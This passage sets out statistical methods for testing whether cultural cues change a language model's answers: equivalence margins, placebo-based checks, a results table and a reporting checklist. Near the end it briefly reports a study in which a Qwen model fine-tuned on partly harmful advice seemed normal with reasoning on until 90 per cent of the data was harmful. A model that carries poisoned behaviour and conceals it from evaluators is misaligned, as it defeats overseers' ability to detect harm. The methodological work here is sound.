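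The Japanese experiment is too small to show that the effect is smaller than five points. Its standard error is 3.2 points, so its 90 per cent interval extends 5.2 points in each direction and would cross the five-point limit even if the estimate were exactly zero. For an 80 per cent chance of passing when the true effect is zero, the standard error would have to be about 1.7 points. Showing that culture has little or no effect on a model's answers therefore takes a much larger experiment than detecting an 11-point effect.

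The margin should come from the smallest effect that would matter in practice. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages. The differences were at most 4.8 points, well within the margin of 10, so the scores were still equivalent for the benchmark's purposes. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of five points to argue against an effect that it defined as five points or more. The paper acknowledges that passing this test doesn't rule out an effect right at the threshold.

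### Checking that the method works

Before trusting the result, the researcher can run the analysis on data where the right answer is known. Kaplan compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Yang and colleagues changed a patient's age from, say, 28 to 29 and asked whether the patient was male, and four of their five measures correctly showed no significant effect. In the Japanese experiment, the researcher can label four of the placebos "Japanese" and use the mixed-effects model to compare them with the other four. There are 35 ways to split the eight placebos into two groups of four. If far more than 5 per cent of these splits give a significant result, the model's standard errors are too small.

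The experiment should also be able to detect an effect of known size. Kaplan created such effects by fine-tuning models on medical advice and controlling how much of it was harmful. A simpler method for cultural prompts is to include Japan's answers to some items in a placebo prompt. The model matches 53 per cent of Japan's answers with placebos, so revealing a quarter of those answers should raise that by up to 12 points. If the analysis misses a gain of that size, it can't be relied on to find an 11-point effect of culture.

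### What each pattern of results means

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Japanese and placebo cues change answers no more often than reruns do, and neither has a signed effect | There is no sign that the model reacts to the cues. |
| Both change answers more often than reruns do, but the main estimate is close to zero and its interval lies within the margin | Adding a detail changes answers, but its Japanese meaning has little effect on agreement with Japan. |
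| The main estimate is close to zero and its interval extends beyond the margin | The experiment is too small to decide. |
| The main estimate is positive, and German cues raise agreement with Japan just as much | The model responds to foreign countries in general, or moves away from its usual answers. |
| The main estimate is positive, and each country's cues work best for that country | The model responds to the meaning of the cues, and its answers move towards the right culture. |
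| The main estimate is positive for "lives in Japan" but not for other Japanese cues | The other cues may be too weak, or the effect may come from the particular words. |
| Agreement with Japan falls below the placebo level for nearly all Japanese cues | The model probably responds to Japan, but inaccurately, perhaps through a stereotype. |
| Japanese cues change neutral scores more than placebos do | Either the cues are disruptive or the model applies culture where it is irrelevant, and the main estimate may mislead. |

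The conclusion applies only to the model and settings tested. Whether the model reasons before it answers can matter a great deal. Kaplan tested a Qwen model fine-tuned on advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on it looked normal until that share reached 90 per cent.

A published study should report:

- the full text of every item, cue and wording, including any dropped after the pilot
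- the model version, dates, temperature and reasoning setting
- the numbers of items, cues, wordings and runs, and which of them the analysis treats as units
- the rerun floor, the paraphrase baseline and the number of refusals for each cue
- all four percentages behind the main estimate, with its confidence interval and the wrong-culture scores
- the number of comparisons, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect, and the margin for any claim of no effect
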